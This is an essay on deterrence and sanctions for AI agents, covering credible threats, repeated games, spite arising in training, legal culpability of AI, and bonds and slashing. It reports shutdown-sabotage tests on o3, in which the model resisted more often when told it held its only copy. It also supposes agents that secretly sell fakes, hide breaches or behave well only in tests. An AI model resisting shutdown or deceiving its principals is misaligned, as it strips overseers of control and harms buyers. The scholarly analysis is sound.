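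1. It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, although a worse agent could.
3. It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself.

The first paradox conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. Kavka replies that intentions can have effects of their own. The intention to retaliate, if it works, ensures that nobody carries it out. The second paradox arises because a rational person's intentions follow her view of the reasons for acting. If she knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, she can't sincerely intend to retaliate by willpower alone. A vengeful agent doesn't have this difficulty, because she wants to punish serious offences however much it harms others.

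Kavka mentions that the good agent could give control of the retaliation to people known to be eager to punish the offence, or to machines programmed to retaliate automatically. If neither is available, she may have to turn herself into someone who would retaliate, for instance through re-education. He warns that she would then knowingly risk committing a terrible wrong later.

Few real threats are like Kavka's paradoxical cases. He accepts that bluffing will usually be promising, and David Lewis, in *Devils Bargains*, praises him for distinguishing the paradoxical cases from other deterrence. Banning a seller for fraud doesn't harm an innocent person the way nuclear retaliation does. If the seller knew the rule and could easily have obeyed it, banning her may be permissible even when it does no good, and if it is permissible, intending it isn't wrong.

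The second paradox still applies in a milder form to an enforcer that cares only about effects. If it bans sellers only when a ban does more good than harm, it can't sincerely intend a ban that it expects to do more harm than good. Its developers could solve this by training it to want retaliation, but they would be doing to the enforcer what Kavka's agent does to herself, with the same risk.

### What repetition adds

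When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

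Suppose they play again and again, and a point in the next round is worth δ points now. This discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1. It is low if the players are impatient or may not meet again. Under permanent retaliation, both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating brings 3 in every round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

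3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 0.5.

Shorter retaliation can work too. A defector first gains 2 by getting 5 instead of 3, then loses 2 in each round of retaliation by getting 1 instead of 3. One round is not enough to deter her if the discount factor δ is below 1, because the loss is no larger than the gain and comes later. Two rounds deter her if 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. Three rounds require about 0.54, so retaliating forever adds little.

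These thresholds matter for software agents that can change their names. If δ is the chance that an agent will still be trading under the same name in the next round, even permanent retaliation won't deter an agent that is more likely than not to disappear.

A player can retaliate in this way without wanting revenge. If she expects the other player to defect, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she defects out of self-interest. But both players would be better off if they agreed to forget the offence and start again at once. A potential defector who expects the victim to agree to this has little reason to fear retaliation, like the marketplace's largest seller.

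One solution is to let the victim gain from the penalty. Suppose that after a defection the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The offender gets 0 in that round and the victim gets 5, so the victim would lose 2 by waiving the penalty. The offender loses 3 compared with normal cooperation, which deters her if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ is at least about 0.67. At that level she also does better to accept the penalty than to keep defecting. But like a fine paid to the victim, the penalty rewards false accusations, here by 2 points. Someone other than the victim should therefore decide whether there was an offence.

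### Mistakes and forgiveness

So far, players have defected only on purpose. Suppose instead that each player makes the wrong move 5% of the time, perhaps because of a software fault, and that the other can't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. The chance that neither player makes a mistake in a given round is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, which leaves a 0.0975 chance of at least one mistake. Permanent retaliation therefore begins after about ten rounds on average (1/0.0975), and only about 13% of pairs would still be cooperating after 20 rounds. The rest would be punishing each other permanently, most likely because of a mistake.

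With two rounds of retaliation, the players would return to cooperation after each accident. They would spend about ten rounds cooperating, two retaliating, and so on. But accidents weaken the threat, as wrongful fines do, because a player who means to cooperate still faces a 9.75% chance of retaliation after each round, while one who means to defect faces about 95%. Both players therefore have to be more patient for the threat to deter them.

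| Length of retaliation | Lowest δ that deters, without mistakes | Lowest δ that deters, with 5% mistakes | Long-run points per round, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2.65 |
| Three rounds | 0.54 | 0.63 | 2.54 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.15 |

An enforcer should choose the shortest retaliation that still deters. Permanent retaliation makes sense only when players are so impatient that nothing shorter would deter them, and even then it will eventually destroy their cooperation.

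Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. They can avoid this by sometimes forgiving a defection. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round. For very patient players, retaliating two times out of three is enough to cancel the gain, so they can forgive one defection in three.

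Language models haven't always been forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, though researchers could change its behaviour by telling it more about that player. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament against 240 classical strategies in which language models did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. The models also noticed within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. A player needs this ability to stop retaliating once the other side has reformed.

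### Reputation, automatic rules and anger

Reputation can give an enforcer that cares only about effects a reason to carry out a threat. If other sellers will hear that the marketplace's largest seller was banned, banning her does some good, because it makes them believe the next threat. But reputation gives the enforcer no reason to act when nobody will find out. It also gives the enforcer a reason to look tough, which may lead it to ban sellers on weak evidence or hide its mistakes.

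A rule that software enforces automatically works even when nobody is watching. The marketplace could program its system to ban anyone found shipping fake chargers, and give its staff no power to make exceptions for profitable sellers. In the experiment with the two trading firms, the Controller had very little discretion to make exceptions. Its threats could be credible without it wanting anything, as long as the firms knew what it would do.

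An automatic rule can punish people who broke it by mistake or not at all. The marketplace can let sellers appeal without weakening the threat if it limits the grounds of appeal. A seller who says that the chargers were genuine, or that her supplier deceived her, is denying that she deliberately broke the rule. Hearing her appeal makes the system more accurate and so improves deterrence. A seller who says that banning her would now do no good is asking for the exception that made the threat unbelievable. The rule needs to exclude only the second kind of appeal. The penalty should also be temporary.

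The operator of an automatic rule can also usually rewrite the software, so the threat is only as credible as the operator's willingness to leave the rule alone. A contract with the sellers, or an outside body that must approve changes, would make it more credible. The target also has to know about the rule. Schelling observes that people can sometimes avoid a threat by making themselves impossible to reach, and a shopping agent that never reads a marketplace's notices is in roughly that position.

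The economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions make people's threats credible by acting as commitment devices (summarised in Collins, 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Anger makes a victim punish a cheat even when doing so leaves the victim worse off. If cheats can tell who gets angry, they will leave those people alone.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that the theory as Frank states it relies on David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which has been severely criticised. On Gauthier's view, it can be rational to adopt a disposition to keep agreements and then to follow it even when breaking one would benefit the agent more. It is hard to explain why a rational agent wouldn't drop the disposition at that point. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but less so for an engineer, who only needs the enforcer to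 act as announced.

Anger also has to be visible. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) models players who sometimes err and can't observe each other perfectly, and finds that a desire for vengeance can make both sides better off. In one long-run outcome, vengeful and non-vengeful players survive together and share the gains, but in another only the non-vengeful survive and the gains disappear. One would expect the second outcome when non-vengeful players can pass for vengeful ones, since they get the same protection without the losses that come from taking revenge.

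Human revenge doesn't closely match what deterrence requires. A 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and colleagues found that people deciding how severely to punish pay more attention to whether the punishment matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. In economic games, people punish partners they know they will never meet again. Language models may have learned something similar, since *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that they put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness.

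An automatic rule with a fixed penalty seems a better way to make threats credible than anger. Both make the enforcer act even when it no longer benefits from doing so, but people can read the rule in advance, correct it, and know when the penalty will end, while a desire for revenge has no such built-in limits.

### How training could produce vengeful AI

AI systems might become vengeful even if nobody wants them to. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Vengefulness counts as spite because a vengeful agent values harm to wrongdoers for its own sake. An agent that punishes only to deter isn't spiteful in this sense, however severe its punishments are. The paper treats retributivism as another name for vengefulness, which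 doesn't quite fit a judge who imposes a sentence out of duty and takes no pleasure in it.

Spite is a concern mainly because it can make destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose two agents would each lose 10 units in a fight. If one of them counts the other's loss as a gain worth half as much, it sees a net loss of only 5, so it will be more willing to fight instead of settling. An AI system would probably also protect its basic preferences from change, so spite that it acquired in training could last.

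Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could favour spite:

1. It can work as a commitment device. If other agents believe that an agent will accept heavy losses to get even, they give in to it more often, and it scores better.
2. It can lead directly to reward. If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent, one with 40 points can beat a rival with 45 by costing that rival 6.
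3. An AI can learn it from people. A system trained to imitate humans who retaliate when it does them no good may learn to value retaliation.
4. It can result from faulty generalisation. An agent that learned to punish in situations where punishment was useful may go on to punish where it isn't.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise warns that competitive training could favour vengefulness, as evolution plausibly did in humans.

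Training may also fail to remove excessive harshness, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would retaliate permanently if the other defected. While both cooperate, neither retaliates, so training does not penalise the policy and the developers see only good behaviour. After release, one of the agents meets an unfamiliar agent that defects by accident, and starts the permanent retaliation that nobody saw during training. Macé and colleagues add that training may favour a simple desire to punish over a complicated calculation of when punishment is useful.

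Developers could partly discourage permanent retaliation by making agents err during training. If each agent erred in 5% of its moves, permanent retaliation would begin after about ten rounds on average and would lower both agents' scores from then on. Macé and colleagues propose a more targeted approach, searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. They also suggest judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and removing needless retaliation from the human examples that AI systems learn from.

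### Would a less spiteful AI be exploited?

If vengefulness deters exploitation, removing it might make an agent easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI with good values could get worse deals from hostile AIs that saw it as less spiteful. Kavka noticed a similar problem. His argument implies that a partly corrupt agent can be wrong to reform if doing so would remove a threat that prevents disaster.

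Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be fairly small. Other agents may not know enough about an AI's training to tell how spiteful it is, or may already have settled on their own strategies. Measures to reduce spite would also matter most for AI systems that have already turned out to have bad goals, and those systems don't need to be protected from a bad bargain. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

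Considering what other agents can see also weakens the case for vengefulness. If they can't tell whether an AI is vengeful, its vengefulness won't deter them, but it will still cause harm whenever someone provokes it. If they can tell, they can probably also recognise a firm commitment to punish that involves no wish to harm. Macé and colleagues mention one such commitment, an "updateless" punishment policy. An agent with this policy responds to a violation in the way it would have been best to commit to before knowing whether one would occur. It would ban the marketplace's largest seller if a policy of banning such sellers prevented enough fraud, but it would have no reason to make the ban longer than the policy required. Macé and colleagues warn that training an AI to follow such a policy may be difficult.

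### Early tests

There is little direct evidence of spite in current AI systems. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) asked eight language models to choose how many points they and another model would receive. In one version, the options were 5 points for itself and 7 for the other, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The model could revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other had supposedly chosen. Some models gave up points to reduce the other model's advantage, while others took as many as they could.

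That behaviour counts as spite only if the models valued the other's loss for its own sake. The instructions described a 100-point evaluation and told each model how it stood against a competitor, so a model might have lowered the other's score because it thought the task was to win. The other model also hadn't done anything wrong, so the experiment is more relevant to envy than to vengeance.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, including one in which a player decides how much money to share. This isn't evidence of spite, since a selfish agent is indifferent to what happens to others rather than wanting them to lose. But it makes the second and fourth routes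 to spite more plausible, because it shows that training on a narrow game can change how a model treats others elsewhere.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions a more direct, then unpublished study of whether training on zero-sum games produces spitefulness. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant to the same organisation for related research on whether examples of a goal in a model's early training data make the model more likely to adopt that goal later.

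A vengeful enforcer and one that follows a binding rule will both punish when punishment does no immediate good. One way to tell them apart would be to offer the enforcer two penalties that look equally severe to everyone else, when the enforcer knows that one hurts the target less. An enforcer that only wanted to deter would have no reason to choose the more painful penalty. If it repeatedly chose that penalty and left itself worse off by doing so, that would be good evidence of spite.

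## Can an AI agent be a fitting target of sanctions?

An enforcer can choose the more painful of two penalties only if its target can feel pain or at least has something to lose, which we can assume of a person but not of software. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account on a marketplace and tells it to sell phone chargers as profitably as it can. The agent finds that counterfeits earn more and ships them without anyone at the company knowing. The marketplace can fine the company. It is less clear that fining, banning or blaming the agent would give it what it deserves or change what it does.

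### Can software be guilty?

In 2015, Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport from an online marketplace. It was part of an art project that gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend there. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to introduce a harder, hypothetical one, in which a program that buys necessities for student rooms learns to include Ecstasy in a way its developers couldn't reasonably have foreseen. They call this a Hard AI Crime because the program has done what would be a crime for a person, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

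Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, which a shopping program seems to lack. Abbott and Sarch answer that courts already convict corporations, either by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or, for some offences, without requiring proof of a guilty mind. A court might also look for something like a guilty mind in the AI itself.

These answers suggest that a court could convict an AI without contradicting itself, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the AI would deserve it. In a Hard AI Crime, no person had a guilty mind that the court could attribute to the AI. Many retributivists also object to convicting human defendants who lacked a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch themselves claim only that an AI can be legally culpable, which they distinguish from being morally responsible.

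They also decide against punishing AI. Punishment might deter some harm and express condemnation, but it could hurt innocent people connected with the system and encourage the idea that AI should have legal rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise considers it impractical to give AI agents the legal personhood that criminal liability would require. It instead discusses duties for people. Developers, for example, could have a duty to make agents follow the law, and whoever deploys an agent could be strictly liable if it doesn't.

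In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley is more willing to hold machines responsible. No programmer can write a rule for every situation in a war, so a military robot has to learn from its mistakes, and people often point out mistakes by blaming whoever made them. The robot therefore needs what Cogley calls "machine guilt". It must represent that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this representation must change how it acts next time. Machine guilt doesn't require pain, and it requires moral competence only in the robot's own field, just as AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but can't play chess.

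Cogley discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the aircraft failed to see that they were surrendering, it made a targeting error. But if it bombed them because other soldiers had recently faked a surrender, it acted for a bad reason. Cogley thinks a future robot could be blameworthy for acting on such a reason, and that whether we have reason to punish it depends on why we punish people. If the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer, punishing a robot that can't suffer won't achieve it.

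Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what blaming AI systems would achieve, mostly leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They argue that blame could change how AI systems behave, as it does with people. This gives us a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They don't think blame would achieve retribution, which they see no value in anyway. Retribution would require blame to harm the system, for instance by causing pain or frustrating a desire, and they doubt that it does this to current AI.

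Moral criticism can be a more useful correction than a bug report, at least for a system that can apply it to new cases. If the marketplace only tells the selling agent that one model of charger is fake, the agent may switch to another fake. Telling it that it deceived buyers identifies what was wrong with all such sales. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that agents built on language models may respond to disapproval because they learned from human text, but adds that nobody knows whether it changes their later conduct. Criticism may also come too late to correct an agent that exists only for a single task.

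### The retribution gap

People may want to punish an AI even if it doesn't deserve punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish but no one is a fitting target. He thinks this gap is much harder to close than gaps in liability. If a fake charger starts a fire, the law can make a company or an insurer pay for the damage, but this doesn't make either deserve to suffer.

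One danger is that people will look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. As Cogley explains, Danaher considers making commanders strictly liable for what their robots do, which might also make them more careful. But punishing a commander who took every precaution comes close to the scapegoating that Danaher fears. Such punishment is easier to defend if commanders know the rule in advance and can decline to use the robots. Cogley doubts that the retribution gap would be so bad if it led people to take other theories of punishment more seriously.

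In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) measured people's desire to punish AI. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and gave each a story about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent in the story was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either completely autonomous or supervised by a human. Participants then rated the agent on four-point scales.

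| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much they would punish it | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On scales from −2 to 2, participants mostly denied that punishing the machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75), but they tended to think it could learn from its wrongs (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which machines would need to pay fines. Participants who expected punishment to deter the machine wanted somewhat more of it (a correlation of 0.34), but those who expected the machine to reform did not (−0.02). So people don't seem to want to punish machines in order to reform them. A replication with 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, supported the findings.

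In another experiment, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer program that had divided money unfairly. They later recognised that money meant nothing to the program. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes this study and calls for more research into what would satisfy people harmed by AI. A consequentialist can count their satisfaction as a benefit, as Bentham did, but that satisfaction can also make an AI a convenient culprit. The paper also mentions that Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot's answers, and that a ruling held the airline as responsible for them as for its website. If the airline had publicly deleted the chatbot instead, some customers might have been satisfied, and the airline could have installed another the next day.

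### Can a fine deter an agent that doesn't want money?

Deterrence works only if the threat matters to the target, whether or not the target deserves punishment. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual threats matter to AI agents. Fines and prison deter people because people want money and freedom, which AI agents don't want by default. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

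Developers could build agents that do want these things, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. A selling agent that wanted money of its own would have a reason to keep some of its principal's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Many failures also have nothing to do with motives. Threatening a customer service agent won't make it more competent if it gets a company's policy wrong because the situation is unfamiliar.

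In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that any competent agent with a goal already adapts to obstacles. If its computer is too slow, for instance, it moves the work to the cloud. A penalty will likewise change the agent's choices if it makes the goal harder to reach and the agent knows about it. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or care about the law. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that shows how language models respond when the legal incentives change.

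Kolt and Arbel et al. can both be right, because which penalties matter depends on the agent's goal. The selling agent is trying to make a profit, so a fine will matter to it if the company deducts fines from that profit. If the company pays them from another budget, the agent has no reason to avoid them. An agent told to deliver 200 chargers by Friday at any price can ignore a fine, but not a suspension. An enforcer that doesn't know an agent's goal can still threaten to take away something nearly every goal requires, such as computing power.

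But an agent that needs computing power has a reason to hide its breaches and resist shutdown, even if nobody designed it to value freedom. Arbel and colleagues cite initial tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. Developers may also be reluctant to build agents that lose business when they break a rule.

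Kolt's alternative comes from Hart. Some people obey the law only to avoid penalties, while others take what Hart called the internal point of view and use the law as a standard for judging their own and other people's conduct. An agent that took the internal point of view would comply even when nobody was watching, and might respect the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. An agent told to make as much money as legally possible would look for loopholes. Kolt accepts that nobody knows how to reliably build an agent that takes the internal point of view, and that it would be hard to tell apart from one that merely behaves well in tests.

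### Plans, training and principals

A $50 fine for selling fakes can prevent more of them by changing the agent's plans, its training or the behaviour of its principal.

The threat of a fine changes an agent's plans, though not its underlying model, if the agent knows about the rule and takes the fine into account before choosing a supplier. A fine for last week's sales affects this week's plans only if the agent still has a record of it, but the published rule can deter even an agent that restarts without memory.

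In training, a developer can subtract penalties from the score that a system learns to increase. Idowu and colleagues describe a version that penalises agents for colluding and for the recent steps that led to it. Training makes the penalised behaviour less common even if the system doesn't foresee the penalty or mind it. But it can also favour breaches that the developer misses. If an agent earns $10 for each fake it sells, and the developer catches one in five and subtracts $50 for it, selling fakes scores zero on average. A fake that nobody can detect still scores $10, so the system may learn to sell better fakes. A marketplace usually can't retrain its sellers' agents, so it would have to rely on their developers.

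Fining the company works even if the agent has no memory and no interest in money, because people there can change the agent's instructions or replace it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) warns that people who are fully liable for an agent will keep tight control over it, which limits what it can do. In the case of the fake chargers, the marketplace wants this tighter control. The paper also considers compulsory insurance, with premiums based on an agent's past performance, reputation and safety certificates.

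Arbel and colleagues don't think penalties on principals are enough. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can hold only Walmart liable. Walmart may have had no way to know what the employee was planning, but the employee could have refrained. The comparison is fair for agents that act in ways nobody could have predicted. But a developer can test an agent thousands of times before releasing it and alter it afterwards, which no employer can do with an employee. So the people behind an AI agent can often prevent more harm than Walmart could.

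### Copies, restarts and new names

A penalty aimed at the agent also has to reach the right agent. People can't easily escape a sanction by changing their bodies or social ties, but an AI agent can potentially copy itself and get new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a "phoenix company", a new business set up to avoid the liabilities of an old one.

*Tempting the Agent* models an agent's choice between keeping a good reputation and abandoning it. In the model, better ratings and a longer record bring an agent more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal. Suppose an agent's reputation earns it $20 a week more than a new account would, and a new account takes ten weeks to catch up. Abandoning the reputation then costs the agent up to $200. If it has enough orders that cheating on them would bring in $500 more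 than delivering them, it gains at least $300 by cheating and starting again with a new account.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an enforcer may need to establish. "Thin" identity links an action to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out an agent with stable goals, whose behavior a penalty can influence. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences, and the law can deter them only by punishing both.

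Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins. Suppose the company runs 50 copies of its selling agent. If they all aim to increase the company's total profit, banning one achieves little, because the other 49 can take over its sales. If each copy aims only to increase its own sales, banning all 50 penalises 49 that may have done nothing wrong. In the Palisade tests, models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models care what happens to their copies. But an enforcer can judge copies only by their behaviour, so it will find it hard to tell which ones share a goal.

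### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve the problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work as follows:

1. One or more people set up the A-corp and publicly register as its owners.
2. The A-corp can hold money, computing power and other property in its own name. It can also make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other AIs. Only actions that carry the certificate count as the A-corp's.
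4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own property. Its owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Courts then wouldn't have to decide which copies make up one agent. The AIs that control the certificate need the A-corp's resources to reach their goals, so they have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like agents with stable goals and to respond to fines as ordinary companies do.

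Competition favours A-corps that keep their money, so if enforcers catch few frauds, a dishonest A-corp may do better than an honest one. The plan also relies on AIs guarding resources, which could set them against their owners in the way Kolt warns about. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety researchers usually see the pursuit of resources as a danger, but think the law can use it as leverage. An AI could also try to escape liability by acting without the certificate, so marketplaces and computing providers would have to refuse to deal with agents that don't have one.

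*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance for AI agents. It is modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with and that limited the owner's liability to its value. But a cap on liability also protects careless owners. If a company puts $100 into the fund and its agent sells $10,000 worth of fakes, most buyers will get nothing back. The required amount therefore has to depend on how much harm the agent could do.

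### Bonds and slashing

Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) presents a proposal by the legal scholar Eric Alston for agents whose principals are anonymous, can't pay or are beyond the reach of the courts. It also covers harm that arises from the interaction of many agents, none of which did anything harmful alone. In a marketplace, it might work like this:

1. Before an agent can trade, someone deposits a bond. The marketplace holds the money and has first claim on it.
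2. The rules define exactly which events count as a breach.
3. When such an event occurs, software takes the money automatically.
4. The agent's credential stops working, so the agent can't go on trading under it.

Alston argues that a bond influences an agent's decisions more directly than the threat of a lawsuit, because the loss is immediate, precisely defined, and taken from resources the agent controls. A bond also makes changing names expensive. The agent that stood to gain $300 by cheating and starting again would gain nothing if it was certain to forfeit $300. If the marketplace caught only half of such cheats, the bond would have to be $600.

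Ethereum, a blockchain with no central operator, already uses automatic forfeiture. Its validators are programs that propose and approve new blocks of transactions, and whoever runs one must deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. A validator breaks the rules if, for example, it signs two different blocks for the same time slot. Anyone who finds both signatures can submit them as proof. The protocol then destroys part of the deposit and expels the validator, a penalty called slashing. It destroys more of the deposit if many validators break the rules at around the same time, since this looks more like an attack.

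Slashing doesn't depend on intent. An operator who runs the same validator on two computers as a backup may sign twice by accident and lose money just as an attacker would, so slashing is closer to a late fee than to a punishment for fraud. The loss falls on whoever supplied the deposit, which may be the operator or customers who lent their ether and had no control over the computers. The validator program has nothing to lose. The protocol destroys the money instead of giving it to victims. An AI agent that managed its own bond and needed the money for its goal would be a more fitting target than a validator, but the money would usually still have come from a person.

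Some owners pledge the same deposit to several services, each of which can take it. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) analyses the risk using the expression

σ²*G*²[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*].

This is the variance of the owner's total loss. σ² is the variance of the loss on each dollar pledged, *G* is the total amount pledged, and ρ is the correlation between failures. *H* measures how concentrated the pledges are and equals 1/*n* for *n* equal pledges. If an owner splits $100 equally among ten services whose failures are unrelated, the variance is a tenth of what it would be with one service. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 55%. At that correlation, pledging the same $100 in full to all ten makes *G* ten times as large and the variance 55 times as large, at least until losses use up the deposit.

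Many AI agents run on the same few models, so their failures may be highly correlated. Kolt warns of this in agents that write or enforce laws, and the same could happen in a marketplace. If a company backs 100 selling agents with one bond and they all make the same mistake at once, the bond may cover only the first few buyers.

Bonds work best when software can verify the breach. Software can check two signatures to confirm that a validator signed twice, but someone has to examine a charger to establish that it is fake, because the marketplace's records can't prove it. Alston accepts that some decisions will need human discretion. He deliberately doesn't propose an optimal bond, because agents will adapt to whatever rule the marketplace chooses. Bonds are also expensive for honest agents. If money costs 10% a year, a $600 bond costs $60 a year even if the agent never cheats. *Tempting the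 Agent* warns that this may also affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

### If AI agents can suffer

Some future AI agents may be able to suffer. If so, an enforcer will owe something to the agent as well as to its principal. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists training with rewards and punishments among the possible causes of suffering in such systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma whose developer makes her suffer, partly to test whether she will still behave well. The paper argues that this wrongs her, because nearly all the suffering is avoidable and most of it isn't for her benefit, but it allows that causing suffering may be permissible when necessary to prevent greater harm.

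For a retributivist, an agent's capacity to suffer would remove one obstacle to punishing it, but wouldn't show that it deserved punishment. A dog can suffer, but few people think it deserves to suffer for biting someone. The enforcer would still have to establish that the agent understood what it was doing and had no excuse, and spare any copies that took no part in the act.

A consequentialist would have to count the agent's suffering as a harm, and add the suffering of every copy that the penalty hurt. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out how hard it would be to measure such suffering, weigh it against that of humans and animals, or even count the systems at risk. An enforcer can usually fine the principal or restrict the agent's access instead, so Bentham's rule against needless punishment would forbid nearly all painful penalties.

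The quarantine model would require the mildest restriction that protected other people. The enforcer should therefore pause a dangerous agent and keep a copy instead of deleting it, if that is just as safe. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* asks whether destroying an AI that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal, and mentions the view that training is like educating a child. On that view, retraining might count as rehabilitation. But retraining that replaced everything the agent valued might be closer to replacing the agent than to rehabilitating it.

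A principal that accepts a marketplace's terms can put its own money at risk, but it can't consent to pain on its agent's behalf. Cogley would prefer to build robots without the mechanisms that cause pain in animals, and thinks we have a duty to try to find out whether a robot can feel pain anyway. Until someone can find out, an enforcer choosing between equally effective sanctions should use the one that would hurt the agent least if it could feel anything.

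## Do AI agents punish, and whom?

Researchers have tested what AI agents do when they can punish, mostly with games that economists first tried on people. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people play a public goods game in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could profit from getting a free-rider to contribute more later. Most people still punished someone, usually a player who had contributed less than average, and contributions rose.

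Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), this time with groups that stayed together. People punished only low contributors in some cities, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. In a few places, this cancelled the benefit of having punishment. Some of the punishment of high contributors may have been revenge by free-riders against cooperators who had punished them.

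### A bystander and an unfair split

*Outraged AI* compares people with four language models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each round, one of two players divides 30 points that they earned together. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. A bystander with 10 points of its own can then accept the split or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, which doesn't change the other player's share. The price varies from 0 to 9 points.

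Each bystander judged 60 such cases. The main study had 1,017 human participants. Each model played 1,017 roles, each based on one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores, so the 4,068 AI agents were only four models. A follow-up added 142 people, for a total of 1,159 human participants.

People punished more often as the split became more unfair, and less often as the cost of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment rate hardly differed between small and large unfairness. It jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high through 20:10. A divider who kept 16 of the 30 points would usually lose all 16. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of it than the other two, while GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

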